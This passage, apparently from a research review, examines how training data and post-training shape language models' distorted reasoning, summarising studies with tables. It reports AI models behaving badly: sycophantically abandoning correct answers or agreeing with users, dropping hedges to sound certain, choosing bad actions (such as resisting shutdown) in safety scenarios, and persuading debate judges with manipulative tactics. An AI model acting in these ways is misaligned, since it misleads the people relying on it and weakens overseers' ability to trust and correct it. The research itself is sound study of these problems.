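Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score of 0 means a model is no closer to its own group than to the other.

| How the models were grouped | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
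|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

The base model affected the biases more than the instruction data did. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning adjusts them only slightly.

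The ranking is convincing, but the groups are not very distinct. Two models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than two with different bases, so most of the difference between any two models had other sources, including chance. The average scores of the researchers' three copies of OLMo, tuned on its usual data, correlated at only 0.49 with those of the published version, and the figure for T5 was 0.59. Some of that mismatch must come from their tuning method, which saved compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and in T5's case from using a sample of the original data.

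The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, and the researchers didn't pretrain any models themselves. Comparing Llama and Mistral removes the difference in size but not the others. The results therefore suggest that something about a base model shapes its later biases, but they don't show that biased human writing is responsible.

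The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Neither base model showed belief bias on valid arguments, but instruction tuning pushed them in opposite directions. OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32, and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most copies of the models still shifted in the same direction as before. So the base model seems to have determined the direction of the bias, and instruction tuning brought it out. If overgeneralisation works like this, testing only base models could miss it, and changing only the instruction data might not remove it.

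### Political stance in the data and in the model

Researchers can also look for the trait in the training text of each stage. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for political stance in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They had two language models label samples from six public training datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Over 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral, and most of the rest leaned left.

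They then compared the stance of the data with that of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the data, they counted the documents that supported and opposed each policy:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

An issue with 75 supporting documents and 25 opposing ones would score 0.5. The models' scores are based on 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. The last column of the table shows how closely the two sets of scores matched.

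| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
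| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |

The match between OLMo's stance and its training data was 0.91 before post-training and rose only to 0.96 after instruction tuning. Ceron and colleagues infer that the resemblance is in place by the end of pretraining. The rise means little because the comparison covers only eight issues and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.59 to 0.98 before, 0.80 to 0.99 after).

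The correlations can't show that the data caused the models' stances, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that all the datasets lean the same way. The stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model matches its own dataset at 0.91, its correlation r with another dataset that matches the first at 0.96 can't be lower than this:

r ≥ 0.91 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.91²)(1 − 0.96²)) = 0.76

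OLMo would therefore match the text used for Falcon quite well, even though it trained on different text. We would see a high correlation if the data shaped the model, but also if both reflected something else, such as which policies are popular among people who write in English online. The instruction data complicates this further, because other language models wrote much of it and may have passed on their own stances.

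The partisan training experiment by Feng and colleagues is stronger evidence of cause, because they changed the training text and the models' answers mostly shifted in the same direction. But none of this evidence measures how either side argues.

### Pretraining copies of a model on different text

Researchers rarely repeat pretraining to change just one thing, because it is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly.

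The researchers trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents that mentioned AI, or menacing non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000, with other web text. The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, written by language models, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. One model's extra documents showed the AI choosing well, for instance by accepting a shutdown, and the other's showed it choosing badly.

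The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. They had based some of the questions on articles about AI safety and others on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
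| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% on the article questions is partly due to training on similar situations, because the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents per question showing good behavior in such situations. They generated none for the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% on those is better evidence that the models learned something general.

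All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. In the social media experiment, instruction tuning also only partly restored the reasoning of the Llama copy trained on short, popular posts.

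The harmful documents had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour if it has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. But when they added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, the harm could persist after post-training. Whether later training removes a bad tendency may therefore depend on when the model picked it up.

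This is the only experiment discussed here that varied pretraining from the start and followed the effect through post-training, but it varied what the text described, not how it was argued. The extra documents taught the models what an AI assistant does. A sober paper on why AI systems might deceive people and a lurid story about a robot uprising would both count as writing about AI, even though the paper might be well argued and the story might contain no argument. The results make it plausible that a habit of argument from pretraining could also persist, but they can't show that models pick up such a habit. The researchers were also able to do only one training run for each kind of text.

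### Why preference training might remove hedges

Unearned certainty is the distortion most clearly linked by evidence to post-training. Developers usually do preference training with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. If it gives hedged answers low scores, the chatbot will learn not to hedge.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a public reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, with the answers worded in 30 different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

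In the usual design, the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies would mean that people prefer the plain reply 99.7% of the time. But in the data used to train this reward model, people chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones.

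People may not have objected to the hedging itself. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, but expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). Writers tend to hedge when they don't know the answer, so some of the hedged texts were probably rejected because they were worse. The reward model could have learned to treat hedges as a sign of a bad answer, and then penalised them in good answers too.

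The models' wording fits this account. In the GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version with preference training expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, although the chat versions had received both instruction tuning and preference training. These comparisons are more direct evidence than the reward scores that preference training is a cause, but all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

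Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A chatbot that changes "may help" to "helps" could therefore mislead people nearly as much as one that adds "certainly".

More recently, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, attributed overconfidence to biases in the training data and the context of a conversation, as well as to training for helpfulness. They found that the frequency of hedges varies greatly between kinds of text, and that five commercial models also expressed uncertainty differently depending on the subject and context. We would expect this if models learned where to hedge from their training text. We found no newer test of how reward models score hedges.

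### Sycophancy before preference training

Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy too, since people like answers that agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by testing three small open models after each stage of training.

They used three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. The second measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has just expressed, where 50% would be neutral. The third scores personal advice for flattery, vagueness and acceptance of the user's assumptions.

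| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
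| Flatters when giving advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Instruction tuning had a much larger effect on advice, raising the scores by 27 to 35 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training starts.

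Their headline figure is that the instruction-tuned models had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. On the opinion test, this overstates how much sycophancy was already present, because a neutral model would score 50. Counting only the points above 50, Tülu had 83% of its later sycophancy after instruction tuning, and OLMo had 68% of what it showed in its final version. OLMo's largest increase on this test came in the last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

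The team also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's internal state that corresponds to agreeing with the user. Instruction and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples. Preference training also favored sycophancy, since in all three families the answers it rewarded scored higher than the ones it discouraged.

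The study makes it harder to say whether a habit comes from training text or from human approval. Instruction tuning mostly uses next-token training on sample answers, so a model that becomes sycophantic at this stage has learned sycophancy from text. But chatbots that had already been through preference training wrote much of that text. If the people who rated one company's chatbot preferred answers that agreed with them, another company's model could learn the same habit by training on that chatbot's answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

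Distorted argument could spread the same way. If an older chatbot's summaries drop the doses and time limits from medical findings, a new model trained on those summaries could learn to drop them too, even if its training text included no careless science journalism.

### Can bad arguments win over human judges?

Preference training could also teach distorted arguments if people tend to choose them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people do. The test was part of research on a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner.

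The researchers had models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use a manipulative tactic. The four tactics were fallacies such as straw men and hasty generalisations, jargon, extra length, and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick with what they heard first. The manipulative side was right about the culprit in some debates and wrong in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

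The tactics moved judgements towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 58.6%. Fallacies alone moved them by 7.1 points, but the interval (−3.9 to 18.0) includes zero, so the study doesn't show that fallacies work on their own.

These effects are probably larger than those of typical manipulative speeches, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six model judges and put off none. Noticing the manipulation seemed to help people resist it, as the 30% who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

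The step from these judges to a model's training is an inference. Liu and colleagues told the models which tactics to use, and they didn't train any model on the verdicts. Standard theory gives a rough idea of what could happen if someone did. At the end of an idealised preference training run, the odds of a model using one kind of reply over another would be:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

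The setting β limits how far training can move the model from where it started. If people choose manipulative replies over others 58.6% of the time, the difference in reward between the two is ln(0.586/0.414), or 0.35. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are manipulative before training. Training would raise that share to 14% with β at 1, and to 78% with β at 0.1.

Real training stops well short of this ideal, and people who rate chatbot answers aren't usually judging a debate. They may also catch more tricks when they know the subject. But the calculation still shows that a fairly weak preference among raters could become a strong habit in a model, even if the pretraining text contained only enough bad argument for the model to be able to produce the tactic.

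The evidence from finished models is less alarming. In the presidential debate test, for example, models made fewer personal counterattacks than the politicians did. This suggests that post-training can discourage one kind of bad argument while encouraging another.

### Do human-like mistakes come from human text?

If models inherit habits of reasoning from people, their mistakes should resemble human ones. In an experiment with 38 models and 383 logic problems, researchers used a psychological theory to predict which fallacies people would commit and checked whether the models' wrong answers matched the predictions.

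Suppose that either Ann has tea and cake, or Bob has coffee and toast. Suppose also that Ann has tea. It doesn't follow that she has cake, because Bob might have coffee and toast while Ann has only tea. Inferring that she has cake is tempting, and it is the kind of mistake involved here.

Stronger models did not get more problems right overall, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the predicted fallacies (ρ = 0.360, p = 0.0265). Reversing the order of the premises made many models less likely to commit these fallacies, as it does with people.

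One explanation is that stronger models are better at predicting human text, including text where people draw the tempting conclusion. This would fit with next-token training, which rewards a model for matching, for example, the overgeneralisations in a diet forum. If this explanation is right, the fallacies come from pretraining, and making a model more capable wouldn't remove them.

But the researchers measured strength by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. These ratings partly reflect how much people like a model's answers, so the correlation could come from preference training as much as from pretraining. Models and people might also make the same mistakes independently. Anyone who reads the premises in order and looks for a quick match between them will be tempted to conclude that Ann gets her cake, whether or not they have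 seen other people make that mistake.

The correlation is also modest. The test covers formal logic, so a model could avoid every fallacy on it and still overgeneralise or misrepresent an opposing view. To find out where the logical mistakes come from, researchers would need to give the same problems to base models and their post-trained versions, and then to models pretrained on text with fewer such mistakes.

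## Would removing distorted argument from training data help?

Removing distorted argument from training data might help, but the closest evidence is about removing toxic language instead. Models trained without toxic text produced less of it but were worse at recognising it. Some small experiments suggest that bad arguments can be useful in training if the model also learns that they are bad.

### The case for filtering

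Next-token training teaches a model to write like its corpus, so removing careless arguments from the corpus should make the model argue carelessly less often. Suppose a filter removes 200 of the 300 careless documents at random from the invented corpus and leaves all 700 careful ones. The careless share falls from 30% to 12.5%. By the same formula as before, the chance of a careless continuation falls from 63% to 36% after "Hot take", and from 4% to 1.4% after an exam question.

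The benefit depends on which documents the filter removes. Suppose it removes the 200 rudest careless documents instead. It would probably catch all 12 that begin "Hot take", but it might miss all 3 that look like exam questions. The chance of a careless continuation after an exam question would then stay at 3 in 73, or 4%. Filtering by tone would reduce the model's rants but not its calm overgeneralisations.

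### What filters select on

Older filters look for signs of poor or offensive text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes the main kinds. The simplest use rules about sentence length, punctuation and repetition, or drop any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. Quality classifiers keep text that resembles a chosen reference collection, such as Wikipedia and books. Toxicity classifiers such as Google's Perspective API learn from online comments that people have marked as profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group.

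*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) tested two more recent quality filters. FineWeb-Edu predicts how a language model would rate a page's educational value. DCLM-fasttext picks out pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The second filter could favour a chatbot's bad habits, such as dropping hedges.

None of these filters scores whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence or whether a reply is fair to an opponent. Wettig and colleagues mention other filters that ask a model to rate how factual a page is, which comes closer. But every sentence in a straw man can be true, as in the reply that industrialisation does not cause all of humanity's ills.

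A filter for argument quality would also make many mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 documents contain distorted argument, and a classifier correctly judges 90% of the distorted documents and 90% of the sound ones. It would remove 45 distorted documents, but also 95 sound ones. Real accuracy could easily be lower, because annotators often disagree about hasty generalisation.

### Sorting the web by topic and format

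Developers could train on fewer pages from the categories where bad arguments are common, rather than judge each argument individually. They would first need to know what their corpus contains. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics, such as politics and health, and 24 formats, such as news articles and tutorials. A large Llama model labelled 100,000 web pages, and two small classifiers learned to reproduce most of those labels. The researchers then used the classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

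Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the corpus, question-and-answer forums 0.8%, and personal blogs 22.9%. Removing every forum would therefore still leave plenty of amateur opinion.

The researchers next looked for the mixture of pages that would most improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

1. They trained 512 very small models, each on a different random mixture of topics or formats.
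2. They fitted a statistical model that predicted benchmark performance from the mixture.
3. They searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance, without using any category at more than 6.5 times its natural share.
4. They combined the best topic and format mixtures and trained a model with about 1.4 billion weights on the result.

The table compares that approach with the two quality filters. The forum shares for the reweighted corpora are the targets that the search produced.

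| Training text | Comment sections and forums | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 8.3% | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Reweighted for MMLU | 8.7% | 33.2 | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| Reweighted for both tests | 6.2% | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 4.4% | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 12.4% | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |

The best mixture for MMLU was worse for HellaSwag, so which text counts as "high-quality" depends on the test. The MMLU scores are also all low, given that guessing would score 25.

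These results give little support for removing forums. The search for MMLU left the share of forum text almost unchanged and used about six times as much academic writing and science. The DCLM filter increased the share of forum text by half and still had the better average of the two filters. Forums may contain useful knowledge as well as bad arguments. None of the nine tests would show whether a model had learned to argue badly from forums.

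The FineWeb-Edu filter, which favours educational pages, seems to work mainly by changing the mix of topics and formats. When Wettig and colleagues copied that mix but chose pages at random within each topic and format, they kept 84% of the filter's average benefit. The filter raised the share of academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%. Abstracts in leading science journals usually generalise, so favouring educational pages could increase the number of broad scientific claims in the corpus.

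### What toxicity filtering costs

Removing toxic text from training data can make a model worse at identifying toxic language, and removing bad arguments might similarly make it worse at identifying bad arguments. Longpre and colleagues pretrained copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on web text from which they had removed different amounts of toxic material. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying it. The models that identified it best were trained on text from which some of the *least* toxic pages had been removed.

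The researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic language before the identification tests, but this didn't make up for what the filtered models had missed in pretraining.

Heavy filtering also lowered scores on question answering. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and cut the average score by 2.7 points, though some of that loss may come from having less text. Removing the least toxic 8% raised the score by 1.7 points. Books help explain this because they contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources but also scored well for quality.

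Filtering training data for one desirable property can make another worse. Removing the lowest-quality 9% of pages improved question answering by 2.5 points on average, but quality filtering also made models more likely to produce toxic text.

These models are now several generations old, and the researchers didn't test whether they could recognize fallacies. If the same trade-off applies, a model that had read few straw men might produce fewer of them but also miss them when a user asks whether an article is fair. A filter that removes whole pages would often remove corrections too, because they tend to appear on the same page as the mistakes they correct.

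### Why toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in pretraining can make the finished model less toxic. They explain this by how a model stores concepts.

A model needs to represent more concepts than its internal state has independent directions, so some of the directions that stand for them overlap. The researchers call the largest overlap between one concept and any other its entanglement:

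entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here each v is a direction of length 1. The overlap is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two that lie along the same line. If N concepts share M dimensions, and N is larger than M, at least one pair must overlap by this much:

largest overlap ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, the minimum is 0.43.

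A concept is hard to suppress when it overlaps with others. Suppose toxicity overlaps with medical vocabulary by 0.8. Moving the model's internal state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medicine, which could damage medical answers. If the overlap were 0.3, the same move would do much less harm. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the researchers found that a rare concept overlapped less with other concepts as they added more examples of it.

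To test this on language, they pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. When 4chan made up 25% of the text, simple classifiers could detect toxicity in the model's internal state slightly more accurately, and more attention heads were especially good indicators of it.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. Steering, one of their methods, shifts the output of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' writing, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text. In each pair, the first figure is for the model trained only on clean text and the second is for the model trained on 10% 4chan text.

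| Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

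Before treatment, the model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

The steering results look stronger than they are, because the same setting damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since their losses were similar. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 compared with 19.8) but no better on the other set (14.3 compared with 13.3). Preference training gives clearer support, because it made the 4chan model far less toxic on both sets at almost the same loss.

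Li and colleagues leave to future work whether their finding applies to features other than toxicity, so its extension to fallacies is untested. Researchers have already found a direction for overclaiming in several small models, which gives some reason for optimism. Strawmanning may be harder to isolate because it depends on what the opponent said.

The mechanism applies to concepts that are rare in the training text. Cleaned web text contains little open abuse, but it probably contains a lot of overgeneralisation. Adding more overgeneralisation might make the habit more common without separating the concept from others.

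### Keeping bad arguments but labelling them

Instead of removing bad arguments, developers could label them. (They could also add good examples, which did more than removing bad ones in the pretraining experiment on AI behaviour, and training on valid arguments improved GPT-2's logic.)

In theory, labelling can work as well as filtering. Suppose a classifier classifies 90% of the invented corpus correctly, labelling 630 careful documents and 30 careless ones "sound". If developers keep only those 660 documents, 4.5% of them are careless. If developers instead keep all 1,000 and put the classifier's label at the top of each, the same 660 are labelled "sound". A model that learned the proportions perfectly would also write carelessly 4.5% of the time after that label.

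The second model would have read the other 340 documents too, so it might be better at recognising bad arguments. But without the label in its prompt, it would go back to writing carelessly 30% of the time.

Real models don't use labels this perfectly. Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method that labels each pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic at the start. Asking for a "non-toxic post" then cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but the score on the other prompts fell only from 31.2 to 30.1.

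In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried labels on politically slanted writing, which is closer to distorted argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training text by responding to pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue, following four editorial profiles that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. It answered requests well when they came from the profile's own side and badly when they came from the other.

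The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on these articles. They trained one without labels, one with a correct description of each article's slant, and one with the same descriptions shuffled at random among the articles. For the test, they labelled the requests "UNBIASED", which had never appeared as a label in training, and included an explanation that the writer treats all perspectives with equal rigour. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the model had served both sides equally well in 1,350 new pairs of requests.

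| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| No training on the slanted articles | 82.0% |

The shuffled labels made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from extra words in the prompt. The model must have learned how the labels related to the writing, and it could apply this to a label it hadn't seen. It also refused fewer requests than the other versions.

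However, the original model was considerably more even-handed than any of the trained models. Training on unlabelled slanted articles lowered its even-handedness score by 32.2 points, and correct labels prevented just under half of that drop. Harris and colleagues say the original model isn't relevant to their question, which is how to cope with training data that is already biased. But it is the most useful comparison for a developer who can choose whether to include such data, and it favours leaving the articles out. The original model did refuse more often, in 8.7% of cases compared with 0.5% for the model trained with correct labels.

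This experiment measures one-sidedness more directly than a political questionnaire, because the judge assessed how well the model argued each side. But the judge didn't check whether the arguments misstated evidence or opponents' views. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only an indication of direction, because the judge was a model from the same family as the writer.

Labels also worked unreliably in their other experiment, which rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong sums. The labels indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label then indicated that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a version trained without labels. But only six of the nine training runs produced this improvement.

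### Training models to prefer sound arguments

Preference training can use bad arguments as examples of what to avoid. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*.

1. They fine-tuned each model on 1,968 short arguments for or against a position, so that it learned the task.
2. ChatGPT wrote four fallacious alternatives to each argument, 7,872 in total. The researchers chose the types of fallacy in proportion to their frequency in an existing collection.
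3. Preference training made the sound argument in each pair more probable and the fallacious one less probable.
4. At the same time, the model had to classify each argument as sound or as one of 13 types of fallacy.

The last step adds a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

The setting λ controls how much the classification matters. Mistakes about common fallacies raise the loss more than mistakes about rare ones.

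The models then wrote arguments on 400 new topics from the same dataset, and GPT-4 checked them for fallacies. The share of arguments with a fallacy fell from 34.5% to 17% for Llama 2 and from 32.5% to 19.5% for Mistral. Most of the improvement was in faulty generalisation, which fell from 27.5% to 7% in Llama's arguments. The same kind of preference training without the classification step reduced Llama's total only to 28%, so learning to classify the fallacies seems to have helped.

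The improvement only partly carried over to a different debate dataset. On 100 topics from it, Llama's total fell from 58% to 45%, but faulty generalisation went from 17% to 18%. The model had apparently learned to avoid overgeneralising only in the kind of argument it trained on.

The arguments were also only 5 to 20 words long, which leaves almost no room for evidence. GPT-4 detected no fallacies of the type that includes straw men in the models' arguments, before or after training. That isn't surprising, because the models had a topic and a side to argue but no opponent's argument to answer.

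Prompting alone had much of the same effect as training. When Mouchel and colleagues gave the original models a definition of fallacies and two examples, and told the models to avoid them, the share of fallacious arguments fell from 55% to 21% for Llama 2 and from 38% to 18% for Mistral. In the summarisation study, by contrast, asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralise more. Definitions and examples may work better than a general request to be accurate.

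### Teaching models why an argument fails

Bad arguments can also serve as exercises. For *Reason from Fallacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn 67 simple statements into 804 fallacious sentences of 12 types. One sentence argues that because Peter, a European, visited China last year, all Europeans have been to China.

The researchers wrote five kinds of question about these sentences. Models had to say whether a sentence was fallacious, pick out a given type of fallacy, supply the conclusion a given fallacy would lead to, work back from the conclusion to the premise, and correct the mistake. The researchers added about 2,900 training examples based on the first four kinds to the usual training data for four tests of logical reasoning.

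The five trained models, all from 2023, improved on all four tests, with gains of 0.1 to 8.3 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Some of the exercises required the models to complete an argument that the question identified as fallacious, and this practice at producing bad reasoning didn't make them reason worse.

Adding labelled fallacies worked much less well. The researchers gave other copies the same number of examples from an older collection that only names the type of each fallacy. Scores fell in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and test, once by 28 points. Li and colleagues conclude that models need to learn why an argument fails. But the older collection also had stray definitions and quiz questions mixed in, and this poor formatting may have caused some of the drop.

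The new exercises were mostly multiple-choice questions, as were two of the tests. The researchers didn't compare the exercises with an equal number of multiple-choice questions about something else, so practice with the format could explain part of the gain. They also scored only the models' answers to logic problems and didn't check whether the trained models committed fewer fallacies in their own arguments.
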